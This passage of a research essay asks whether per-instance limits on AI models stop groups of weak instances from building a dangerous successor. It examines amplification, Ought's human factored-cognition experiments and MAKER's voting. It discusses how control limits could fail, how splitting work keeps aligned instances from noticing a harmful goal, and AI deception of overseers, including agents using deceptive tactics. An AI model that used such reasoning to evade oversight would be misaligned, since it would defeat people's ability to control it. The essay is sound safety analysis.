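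Building a successor involves many subproblems too, so at first sight the objection applies equally to the dangerous task. Give it the same 200 subproblems and the same 99%, and it also has a 13% chance. But a group that wants a stronger AI, and doesn't mind which, can choose among routes. It could collect better data, find a better training method, or make training cheaper and use the savings on a larger model. With ten such routes, each with an independent 13% chance, the chance that at least one works is 76%. (Real routes would not be independent. If no group can work out why training runs fail, for instance, that could block all ten.)

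A group doing alignment research can also choose among routes, but fewer of them are acceptable. A group stuck on a step could run a blind search over thousands of programs and keep whichever scores best, even if nobody understands why it works. If the group cares only about capability, it can use whatever the search finds. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that well-intentioned members can still run a search whose results are not aligned, and that amplification works only if it adds capability without such searches.

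Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem illustrates the difference. It is easy to verify that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, since one can run it and look at the cube. It is much harder to verify that the program does only that, and doesn't also make the computer's memory chips emit mobile phone signals. A group that wants a powerful successor, whatever else it does, needs only the easy kind of test, but a group that wants a safe one needs the hard kind, because it must rule out every harmful side effect.

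An overseer must also judge well every time a mistake could be disastrous, for as long as the system is running, whereas a successor has to be built only once. A failed attempt to build one often wastes only computation. If each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of working, 150 independent attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Overseers might notice the failures and intervene, but only if they are watching the group as a whole.

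Finally, the members have to cooperate, but none of them has to be aligned. An aligned instance might refuse to help if it recognised what its part of the work was for, but dividing the work makes that harder to recognise.

### What a limit takes away

So far the comparison has favoured danger. But the limits themselves remove some of what makes amplification powerful, above all distillation.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the method as a recursion. With H for the human and A[n] for the agent after n rounds, the next agent is

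A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

An enforced cap on model strength allows Amplify, because that step only adds copies and a person, but forbids Distil if the resulting agent would exceed the cap. The group can still nest amplifications, but only a few layers deep.

At 1,000 calls a round, twenty nested rounds would take 10⁶⁰ calls. If each call takes a second, 300 million copies running for a year can make about 10¹⁶ calls, which is enough for five rounds. Five rounds may still be enough to do something dangerous, since they would amount to an organisation far larger than any people have built. But it doesn't follow that limited groups can do whatever iterated amplification can do in a hundred rounds.

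Storing results for reuse makes up for some of the loss. In the 2018 shuffle puzzle, a group forbidden to train anything could work out once where every item lands after six shuffles, record the results in a table, and use the table twice to find where an item lands after twelve. Ordinary software can do the same for any step that recurs. This saves little work when each subquestion is new, as in much of research.

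Some limits still allow distillation. A rule that each instance must stop after an hour doesn't limit how much the instance can do in that hour. A developer could train a model on the work of a group of instances that ran for a thousand hours in total, then run that model for 50 minutes without breaking the rule. Only a cap on the model's strength, or on the computation used to train it, would prevent this.

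Counting on the ban is also circular. A distilled model stronger than the cap is itself a forbidden successor, so by training one the group would already have done what the limit was supposed to prevent. The ban therefore restrains developers who follow the rules, but it stops a hostile group only if something else keeps that group from training models. The group must still build its first unrestricted successor using only limited instances, but the limit does not apply to that successor.

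Limits on each instance also have a drawback for developers who follow them. A developer who keeps every instance below a fixed level of strength cannot run iterated amplification for long, and so has to give up the repeated form of the method and rely on large groups of weak instances.

### Starting below a human

Amplification usually starts from something about as capable as a person. Christiano suggested beginning the research with human workers who each think for an hour, and his procedure has a human at every stage. A limit on each instance can be set well below human ability. If there is a universality threshold, as Christiano believes, amplification could succeed when it starts from humans, while instances kept below the threshold could never add up to anything dangerous.

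Yudkowsky thought the realistic version of the proposal would start with agents less capable than an average human, and he doubted that it could work. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. If his doubt is justified, limiting each instance may also limit what the whole system can do.

Two things weaken it. First, a language model has read a great many books, while the earliest inventors had none. An instance trained on textbooks may be able to state the optimization method that Yudkowsky's one-day workers had to invent, even if it could never have discovered it. To create the kind of obstruction Yudkowsky describes, a developer would have to limit what instances know as well as how well they reason. Second, a good library could serve as memory for one-day workers and might give them the kind of shared culture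 Ngo describes, which workers who leave nothing behind lack.

A limit low enough to rule out these possibilities may also rule out most of what people want from AI. This is Bostrom's dilemma about stunting, except that developers now have to find a limit that keeps even very large groups harmless and still leaves the instances worth running.

### If factored cognition fails

If factored cognition turns out not to work, that usually won't show that limits on each instance are safe. Factored cognition puts its workers under conditions that ordinary groups avoid, so the groups that fail are usually less capable than the groups the limits must hold back.

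Ten engineers designing an instrument talk to each other constantly. The one who writes the software learns about the sensor, and the one who chose the sensor learns what the customer wanted, so somebody is likely to notice a problem that involves two jobs. A hundred engineers who each had a tenth of the time and couldn't talk to each other would probably produce nothing that works. Their failure would show that the job can't be divided into isolated fragments, but not that the original ten can't build the instrument.

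Instances under most limits are closer to the ten. A cap on model strength doesn't stop them from reading the same files, asking each other questions, or leaving notes for their successors. If people who are allowed to write each other only a few lines fail to solve a problem, that is evidence about limits that isolate instances just as strictly, but weak evidence about a limit that leaves communication and memory free. To support such a limit, the result would have to show groups failing even when they share everything it allows.

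Factored cognition could also fail in ways that would not prevent a group of instances from building a dangerous successor. It might cost ten times too much to compete with other AI systems, but that expense would not stop a determined government. Or the groups might be highly capable but too untrustworthy for alignment researchers to use.

This means there are two questions to answer. One is whether weak instances can together do *oversight tasks*, such as judging whether a stronger AI's plan is what its overseers intend. The other is whether they can together do dangerous tasks. The answers give four outcomes:

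| Can weak instances together do oversight tasks? | Can they together do dangerous tasks? | What follows for amplification | What follows for limits on each instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Groups of weak instances can help to oversee stronger AI | They protect little, so safety depends on good oversight and on restricting groups |
| Yes | No | Groups of weak instances can help to oversee stronger AI | They protect well, and a developer can use both ideas, though without distilling past the cap |
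| No | Yes | It can't supply the oversight | They protect little, and amplified overseers can't make up for it |
| No | No | It can't supply the oversight | They protect well for as long as every instance stays weak, but strong AI would need some other form of oversight |

Developers who count on both ideas are assuming that the second row is correct. The third row seems more likely, because a dangerous group can choose its route, try repeatedly and ignore side effects, while overseers can do none of these freely. A very low cap would reduce the danger, but it would also give the overseers weaker instances to work with.

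## Experiments with people who see only a fragment of the task

Researchers can use volunteers in place of weak instances to test whether tightly limited workers can do a hard task together. From 2018 to the end of 2019, the research organisation Ought ran such tests, giving each participant only a few minutes or a few hundred characters of text. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that the organisation used people because machine learning was not yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning.

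### Programming in ten-minute turns

In autumn 2018 Ben Goldhaber organised a relay for Ought with puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. (A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.) The first player had ten minutes on the puzzle and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a player who had seen none of this took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody computed the right answer. Project Euler confirms right answers automatically, so the players had a *checker*, a reliable test of whether a proposed answer is right.

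The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for 48 hours in total. They started 40 puzzles, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four.

The players solved 4 of the 40 puzzles, but their 48 hours of work averaged only 72 minutes per puzzle. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle. Many chains may therefore have ended before the players had spent as long as a lone programmer would need, and a relay needs extra time because every player has to catch up. The relay was probably slower than solo work, but nobody knows how many of the other 36 puzzles players would have solved in longer chains.

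In the longest chain, 41 people worked for nearly seven hours on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers and made substantial progress, but they didn't solve it. One line of their code wrongly set the first digit of a number to "False", and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. A checker can show players that their answer is wrong, but not which line is wrong, and by then the program was hard to search in ten minutes. Somebody with a free afternoon could probably have found the mistake by reading the program from top to bottom.

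Catching up also took a lot of time. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times spent the whole turn reading the puzzle and the earlier attempts. This player made the most progress when the notes set out a next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no understanding of the rest of the puzzle. Other players began to label their notes so that people would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, however, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the answer.

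Ought concluded little from the relay, for several reasons. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so a chain might have failed because its players lacked the skill. Players took several attempts to learn that the group does better when they make the next player's work easier than when they rush ahead. They were also strangers to one another, so they couldn't be confident that the code they inherited was sound. Ought never ran a rigorous comparison with solo programmers, and it later set the relay aside.

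The relay is mildly discouraging for amplification. The players could see the whole puzzle and had a checker and shared notes, and most chains still did not reach an answer. However, nobody had the job of splitting the puzzle, as an orchestrator would in amplification, and most players had little practice.

The relay also resembles a cap on runtime without a limit on memory, but the failure of the 41-person chain may not show that such a cap would be effective. A person can need ten minutes to read ten pages, while a language model needs seconds, so a one-hour cap would hold instances back in the same way only if catching up on earlier work took most of the hour. Inexperience would also matter less, because whoever runs the instances can give them all the same instructions for writing notes and testing code.

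### Trees of questions

In late 2018 Ought also tested an arrangement closer to factored cognition, in seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each person saw one small workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could pass subquestions on to others. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said its early experiments were small and involved people who knew the research background, so these participants at least understood what they were trying to do.

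Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours each this way, and the participants finished only a few. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

These figures imply a roughly twelvefold slowdown, and Christiano thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom amplification. But a twelvefold slowdown would do little to deter a government that badly wanted a successor, so it offers no reassurance to anyone relying on per-instance limits. The slowdown could be far larger for tasks harder than reading comprehension.

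The time limit may have caused part of it. Ought found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, which perhaps made the questions harder than necessary. It came to prefer limits on how much each person could read and write, such as 400 characters in a workspace, which keep people isolated without hurrying them.

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to judge answers, which it called *factored evaluation*. Judging is often easier; for example, checking a finished sudoku is faster than solving it. Ought had also found that answering any interesting question took extremely large trees of subquestions.

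In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a Pitchfork music review said about an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new contest, in which another judge chose between the experts' replies.

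These trees grew very large too. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies they found suited only this game and these reviews. It concluded that a few people would have to concentrate on devising better strategies. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

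This is discouraging for amplified oversight, where weak judges must also decide whether to trust better-informed experts. It matters less for the dangerous task, because a group building a successor may not include anyone trying to mislead it. The group still needs a good plan for dividing the work, and Ought's experience suggests that it won't get one without deliberate effort. Limiting each instance is therefore more useful against a group with no organiser.

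### Judging one step of an argument

In January 2020 Ought published a simpler experiment, in which judges didn't ask questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then built the best case for the claim, true or not, as a *claim tree*. In the largest trees, several subclaims supported the claim, and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

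Each judge saw only one step, and none saw the review. Some read a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others read the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

Ought built three versions of each tree and analysed 49 trees, for which it had collected 2,722 judgments. It turned these into verdicts using a percentile and a threshold. The percentile determined whether a low, middling or high judgment represented each step, and the step passed if that judgment exceeded the threshold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

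| Depth | What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim with quotes for and against it | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 because Ought originally made 51 trees.)

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Ought chose the percentile and the threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. At depth 0 the judges could only guess, and the method still scored 0.55, which suggests how much choosing the percentile and threshold this way can raise the score. The method got 33 of 51 claims right at depth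 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, and Ought did not claim that the difference was significant.

Other reasonable settings did worse at depth 2. The 25th percentile with a 50% threshold gave an accuracy of 0.59, and the median with a 75% threshold gave 0.55.

The 0.69 came from using the 1st percentile, which with seven or eight judgments per step is practically the lowest one, and a threshold of 23%. The group therefore did best when one very sceptical judge was enough to reject a claim. This makes sense because the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert had written something false.

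Ought listed further weaknesses. Its own staff wrote the claims and built the trees, and they had instructions to pick claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Some judges at depth 2 could also read more text than the judges at depth 1. The experiment gives some evidence that people who each see one step can together spot some bad arguments, but no good evidence that they do better when the argument has more layers. Amplification depends on that improvement because it would handle harder questions with deeper trees.

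### What the judges could not see

Ought examined the mistakes that occurred with the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. The group had accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these trees the judges had not noticed that a crucial piece of evidence was missing.

One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. It rested on four subclaims:

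1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the politically charged reception of the film.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judges of the final step had to assume that all four claims were true. None of the four establishes what the excitement was about, but the main claim seems to follow from them because three concern politics and the fourth concerns excitement. In the review, the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Somebody who had read the review could have pointed this out at once, but the second expert could reply only with quotes from it, and a review doesn't contain sentences about gaps in somebody else's argument.

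A very careful judge might still have noticed the gap by asking what exactly the reviewer was excited about. In another tree, care would not have been enough. The claim was that a film features high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college, but the clues were scattered through the review and the opposing expert had only 200 characters. For cases like this, Ought estimated that the claim is more than 60% likely given the quote alone and less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who reasons perfectly from the quote will therefore get it wrong, and adding more judges doesn't help if they all read the same quote.

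Showing only fragments of a text can also hide the evidence for a true claim. One film review described a woman's miserable encounters with a racist, an inconsiderate driver and a man who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole made the film sound good, though no single sentence did. An expert who has to prove with short quotes that the reviewer liked the film therefore has little to quote.

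This is a serious weakness for amplification, because an AI system that wanted to deceive its overseers would look for statements that are convincing only out of context. Larger trees might help, as Ought hoped, if some workers had the job of asking what the context was. A group of instances building a successor would be in the judges' position only if each instance could read just a few hundred characters and couldn't tell the others what it had read.

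### Strict isolation and ordinary teamwork

Ought's participants worked under conditions that few teams would choose.

| Setting | What each worker sees | Main limit on each worker | How workers share what they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The whole puzzle, with everyone's notes and code | Ten minutes a turn | Notes for the next player |
| Reading-comprehension trees | One workspace | Usually 90 seconds | Subquestions and answers |
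| Claim trees | One step of an argument | A few hundred characters | Not at all |
| Ordinary engineering team | Whatever the job requires | Working hours | Conversation, meetings and shared files |

The participants were isolated, hurried or inexperienced, and sometimes all three, so it's unclear which handicap caused a poor result. Isolation matters most for amplification, because developers can give instances more time and better instructions, but a strict form of factored cognition has to keep each piece self-contained. If John Wentworth is right that overseers must be able to split nearly every problem they meet, even a few tasks that are hard to split are strong evidence against the strict form. The results would be weaker evidence against a looser form, such as the "strong HCH" in which workers talk freely and share a memory.

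The same failures are evidence for limiting each instance only if the limit would leave a dangerous group of instances as isolated, hurried and untrained as Ought's participants were. A tight cap on context isolates instances if they also cannot exchange notes, and a very short runtime hurries them, but none of the commonly used limits prevents a group from being trained.

A better test of limits would give the same people the same puzzles under several conditions. Some would work alone without a time limit, some in ten-minute turns with strangers, and some in ten-minute turns with a practised team that could talk at any time. If the practised teams failed as often as the strangers, there would be more reason to trust a ten-minute cap, at least for workers who read as slowly as people do. If they did nearly as well as the solo programmers, the cap would provide very little protection. Ought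 began to run relays with regular teams but did not publish such a comparison.

Success would have been more informative than the failures were. If strangers with ten minutes each had solved most of the puzzles, a practised team with more time would surely have solved them too, and a runtime cap would have looked weak. But the four solved puzzles are too few, and too easy for a single programmer, to support that conclusion.

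### From people to machines

Ought ended its human experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019, according to Ought (2020), and began to build Elicit, a forecasting tool that later became an AI research assistant. A follow-up to the claim-tree experiment had seemed likely. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong. A reader, Wei Dai, later asked there whether this was the final update and what it implied for alignment schemes that depend on factored cognition, but nobody replied.

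One reason, according to Ought's other writings, was money. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argues that good reasoning can become abundant only through automation, because "human work is too expensive". It still counts factored cognition among the "yet unproven" approaches that might take machine learning beyond human performance.

The other reason was that the experiments were hard to learn from. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, a staff member recalled that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether the method didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Their findings seemed "brittle" and unlikely to hold up in practical use. A product, Elicit, gave them real tasks. For example, Elicit might split the question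 of whether a medical trial was double-blind into smaller ones, such as whether there was a placebo, and then whether each relevant paragraph mentions one.

Ought kept working on factored cognition without claiming to have shown that it works. Its project overview, *Factored Cognition*, lists a software library for combining calls to language models and a tutorial on writing such programs, both from September 2022. Ought said at the time that models were "barely" capable enough to stand in for crowd workers, which limited what it could learn from them.

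Better models remove a difficulty that Ought never fully solved with people. Its pool of judges was so small that many evaluated several steps of the same tree, and it had to discard judgments from people who said they had seen too much. With a model, a researcher can start a new instance with an empty context for every step, then give the same model the whole review and measure how much the isolation reduced performance.

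## How voting turns unreliable steps into a reliable whole

In Ought's longest relay, one wrong line of code survived to the end because each player built on whatever the last one had left. If several players had written each line separately and kept the version most of them agreed on, the mistake might never have got in. People are too expensive for that much duplication, but calls to a small language model cost very little. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that duplicates every step in this way. Using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, MAKER made 1,048,575 consecutive moves without a mistake.

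### One move per call

The moves solve Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so six disks take 63 moves and twenty take just over a million. Leading models of 2025 that had to write out the whole solution alone usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

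In MAKER, each model call produces one move. The call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. A program then passes the new position to the next call. Each call therefore starts afresh, without the growing record of past output that a model working alone would have to use.

The program also makes several model calls for each step and accepts the first answer that gets *k* more votes than any other answer. In the million-move run, *k* was 3, so most steps ended as soon as three calls agreed.

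Before the vote, the program discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or breaks the required format. One such reply treated three moves as legal when the rules allowed only one, then repeatedly contradicted itself until it ran out of space. Short replies were wrong about once in a thousand times, and replies of more than 700 tokens about once in ten. Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding them still mattered because confused replies tended to be wrong on the same steps, where they could outvote the right answer.

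### The arithmetic of voting

Let *p* be the chance that a single call gets a step right. In the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with each other, so the vote is a race between one right answer and one wrong one. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by *k* is then

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), which equals 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If a task has *s* steps, all of them must be right, and mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

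(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 1,000,000, the chance of success without voting (*k* = 1) is 0.99 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero. The ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, so with *k* = 3 a step goes wrong about once in 99³ times, or once in 970,000, and the whole task succeeds with a probability of about 0.36. With *k* = 4, a step goes wrong about once in 96 million times, and the probability of success rises to about 0.99. Shorter tasks need a smaller *k*. A 500-step project has a 95% chance of success with *k* = 2.

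Each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to be equally reliable. The required lead *k* therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

The saving depends on keeping the pieces small. Two calls that each make 1,000 moves will rarely produce identical lists, so votes seldom accumulate for any one answer. By the paper's cost formula, giving each call 1,000 moves at *p* = 0.99 would cost more than 10,000 times as much as giving each call one move. A group that relies on voting therefore already has a reason to keep each job short, and a cap on runtime, memory or tools would hardly have affected MAKER, whose calls were brief, remembered nothing and used no tools.

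A cap on model strength could have affected it by lowering *p*. The formula shows what that would cost a group that wants a 90% chance of completing a million steps:

| Chance that one call is right (*p*) | Lead required (*k*) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.51 | 402 | 20,100 |
| 0.5 or less | No lead is enough | – |

A cap that reduces *p* from 0.99 to 0.6 makes each call 40 times as likely to be wrong, but the whole job needs only about 50 times as many calls.

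### When the wrong answer wins

Everything changes at the bottom of the table. With a required lead of 100 votes, a step with *p* = 0.51 comes out right about 98% of the time, and a step with *p* = 0.49 about 2% of the time. Below one half, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain. (In practice the right answer needs only to be likelier than any single wrong one. It can win with 30% of the votes if seven wrong answers get 10% each.)

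The Marquis de Condorcet published the first mathematical result on how voting can make a group reliable in 1785, for juries that choose between two verdicts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If each juror is right more than half the time, and the jurors' mistakes are independent, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. A philosophy chapter also called *Jury Theorems* describes the independence assumption as "highly problematic".

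Correlated errors are just as problematic for copies of one model. A model that gets 99% of its answers right might have a 1% chance of error on every step, in which case voting removes nearly all its mistakes. Or it might always be right on 99% of the steps and always wrong on the rest. It would then fail on 10,000 steps of a million-step task, and adding more votes would not correct those errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) states more generally that the gain from voting shrinks to zero as the correlation between errors rises to 1.

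MAKER's errors were close to the first case. When the researchers tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong in both tests. But in the full run, step 10,241 took 18 votes. Some calls read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. These calls all proposed the same illegal move, but they didn't all write the resulting position the same way, which split their votes. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed that it would keep its lead.

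Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps that voting could not correct in a puzzle that takes fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other across an empty cell, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. As with MAKER, the researchers supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves, but in the larger puzzles it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Usually it lost count in a long row of identical checkers and wrote down one too few. Because it kept making the same mistake, extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer.

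| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Puzzles solved with voting | Puzzles solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

The last column shows a partial fix. When calls return different moves, the LEAD system requests the next eight moves instead of one, starts some of these attempts one move earlier, and votes on what they imply for the disputed move. This used four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. The method works because a model may fail at a position only when it has to start there. For the hardest move in one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move and every time when it started two moves earlier.

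Tests on whole questions, not split into steps, show how common shared mistakes are. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and collected up to 64 answers per question from each model. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other, because the model's most common answer was wrong. Average accuracy still rose by three or four points, because voting gained more on the other questions than it lost on these. Even where the better model's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only about half the time, so agreement was a poor way to detect shared mistakes.

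Stronger models have fewer questions that they usually get wrong, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same two models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons, but problems that the model usually got wrong became 2.7 times rarer. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit from voting was about the same.

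To make the instances' mistakes differ, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each call. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work suggesting that such variation doesn't raise the maximum accuracy voting can reach, because the errors stay correlated. Mixing models might also help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models made errors on largely different moves in Checkers Jumping. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

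These results probably exaggerate the trouble a well-organised group would have. A multiple-choice question offers few wrong answers, so instances can easily pick the same one. A group may also be able to split a hard question into steps that instances each get right often enough for voting to help.

### What a limit would have to do

A per-instance limit therefore protects against voting groups only if it makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one on some necessary step. One such step is enough, however good the instances are at the other 999,999. Limits also benefit from the difficulty of finding that step, since the vote gives a group no sign that the answer it agreed on is wrong.

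But an unreliable step only stops the group if the step is necessary and stays too unreliable for voting to work, whatever the group does. Lookahead made o4-mini reliable enough on some hard moves for voting to work again. Pushkin and Abbé also suspect that numbering the checkers would have prevented many of the slips, though they didn't test this. If so, better notation could substitute for a stronger model. And where a verifier exists, the right answer only has to turn up once, even if it wouldn't win a vote.

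A group can also hand a hard step to ordinary software. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested nine models on requests to edit a 3D scene. At first each model had to work out which objects a request referred to and which operation to use. The smallest, with about half a billion parameters, scored 27% overall, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89%. When a program took over those two jobs wherever the request was clear, the smallest model scored 85%, close to Fable's 90%. The program chose the right operation only 86% of the time, whereas Fable alone had been right every time.

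The models still handled the unclear requests, filled in the values for each edit and named unlabelled objects from their descriptions. The smallest model nearly matched Fable at filling in values (86% against 91%), but scored 67% against Fable's 100% at naming objects, in a test with only nine such objects. A cap on model strength could still prevent weak models from doing steps like naming. Whether the cap works then depends on whether building a successor includes a step like this that nobody can divide, check or give to a program.

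### Execution and insight

MAKER's million moves are little evidence that weak instances can divide a task themselves, because the researchers had already divided it. Every prompt contained a complete strategy: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The paper acknowledges that a few lines of code could solve the puzzle this way. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy so that they could test *execution* (carrying out a plan) separately from *insight* (coming up with one). In its own announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant AI Lab describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

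The models could probably have produced this plan themselves, since they usually produce the same strategy when asked for one. But Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a published solution. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure *p* and choose *k* before they started. That would not be possible for a research project whose answers are unknown.

In a preliminary experiment, a second version of MAKER multiplied large numbers and generated its own way to split each multiplication. Some calls proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system then split the smaller problems in the same way, down to a fixed depth, and voted on their solutions too. Every call used gpt-4.1-mini. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers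 and reached 95% accuracy on those with two six-digit numbers.

This is evidence that the same small model can both split a problem into steps and carry them out. The evidence is limited, because multiplication has a standard method, taught in schoolbooks that were presumably in gpt-4.1-mini's training data. It doesn't show whether the model could split a problem that nobody has split before.

The research group EleutherAI had earlier found that working step by step helped GPT-3, a much weaker model, with arithmetic but not with word problems. On nested arithmetic, it raised accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest expressions and from 2% to 17% on the most complex. On word problems with five possible answers, accuracy stayed between 21% and 22% with or without worked examples, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The steps in those examples left out conceptual leaps, such as seeing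 that a question calls for multiplying speed by time. Current models make such leaps easily, so the result doesn't show what they can do, but it does show why writing out a solution in steps is not always enough. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) argues more generally that each step has to be within the model's ability, and that open-ended work with no standard for judging single steps may not divide into such steps at all.

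Later work has not settled how far MAKER's method extends. LEAD tested a harder puzzle but again supplied the strategy. Cognizant AI Lab's May 2026 round-up, *Latest AI Research & Innovations*, lists no version of MAKER for harder tasks.

Limiting each instance might prevent a group from inventing a better training method, because that takes insight. But following a detailed recipe for a stronger model is mostly execution, which is where voting works best. If somebody publishes or steals such a recipe, the group no longer needs the insight.

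### Small models, very large tasks and safety

Meyerson and colleagues make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They say that small models can suffice for very large tasks, and that current models already have nearly all the "raw intelligence" needed to build "great superintelligent skyscrapers" out of many small calls. They also say that working this way is safer. A call with one small job needs very little information, so people can confine it and audit its work. Independent calls have less chance to collude, and small models avoid harmful behaviour that can arise in more powerful ones.

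As a defence against a misbehaving model, much of this is convincing. A call that sees one position in a puzzle can hardly pursue a long-term scheme, and if one call in a hundred sabotages its move, the others outvote it. (If every copy has the same harmful tendency, they will vote for the sabotage together, because it is then one more correlated error.)

Restricting each instance is a much weaker protection against a person who wants a dangerous result. Voting makes the group reliable at carrying out whatever plan that person writes. If small models really can do work on the scale of whole organisations, some of that work could be building a successor. A cap on model size that permits gpt-4.1-mini would not prevent this, because it would permit every call involved. The narrow view that makes each call easy to confine also helps this person, since it keeps aligned instances from seeing the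 overall goal and refusing.

The two claims are most compatible when people supply a harmless plan and the calls only execute it. When the system makes its own plan, some calls need to see more of the task. In the multiplication experiment, the calls that made the first split had to see the whole problem. In a large research project, the calls that divided up the work would have to understand its aim, and could steer it. So the version of MAKER that could come closest to replacing a powerful model gives up some of the isolation that the safety claim relies on.

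Several of the same researchers have since built TerraLingua, a world in which AI agents share information and compete for resources. Cognizant AI Lab reports that some agents used deceptive tactics to gain an advantage. MAKER's calls had no rivals to deceive and each handled only the next move, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of how small models behave when they can talk to each other and plan.

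## Teams of language-model agents compared with one stronger model

MAKER could use voting because every step of its puzzle had one right move. Voting rarely works for open-ended tasks. Eight programmers fixing the same bug will probably write eight different fixes, and several may work, but none will have a majority. The group has to make several complete attempts and then pick a good one, so how far many weak instances can replace a strong one depends largely on how well they pick.

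### Repeated tries with a checker

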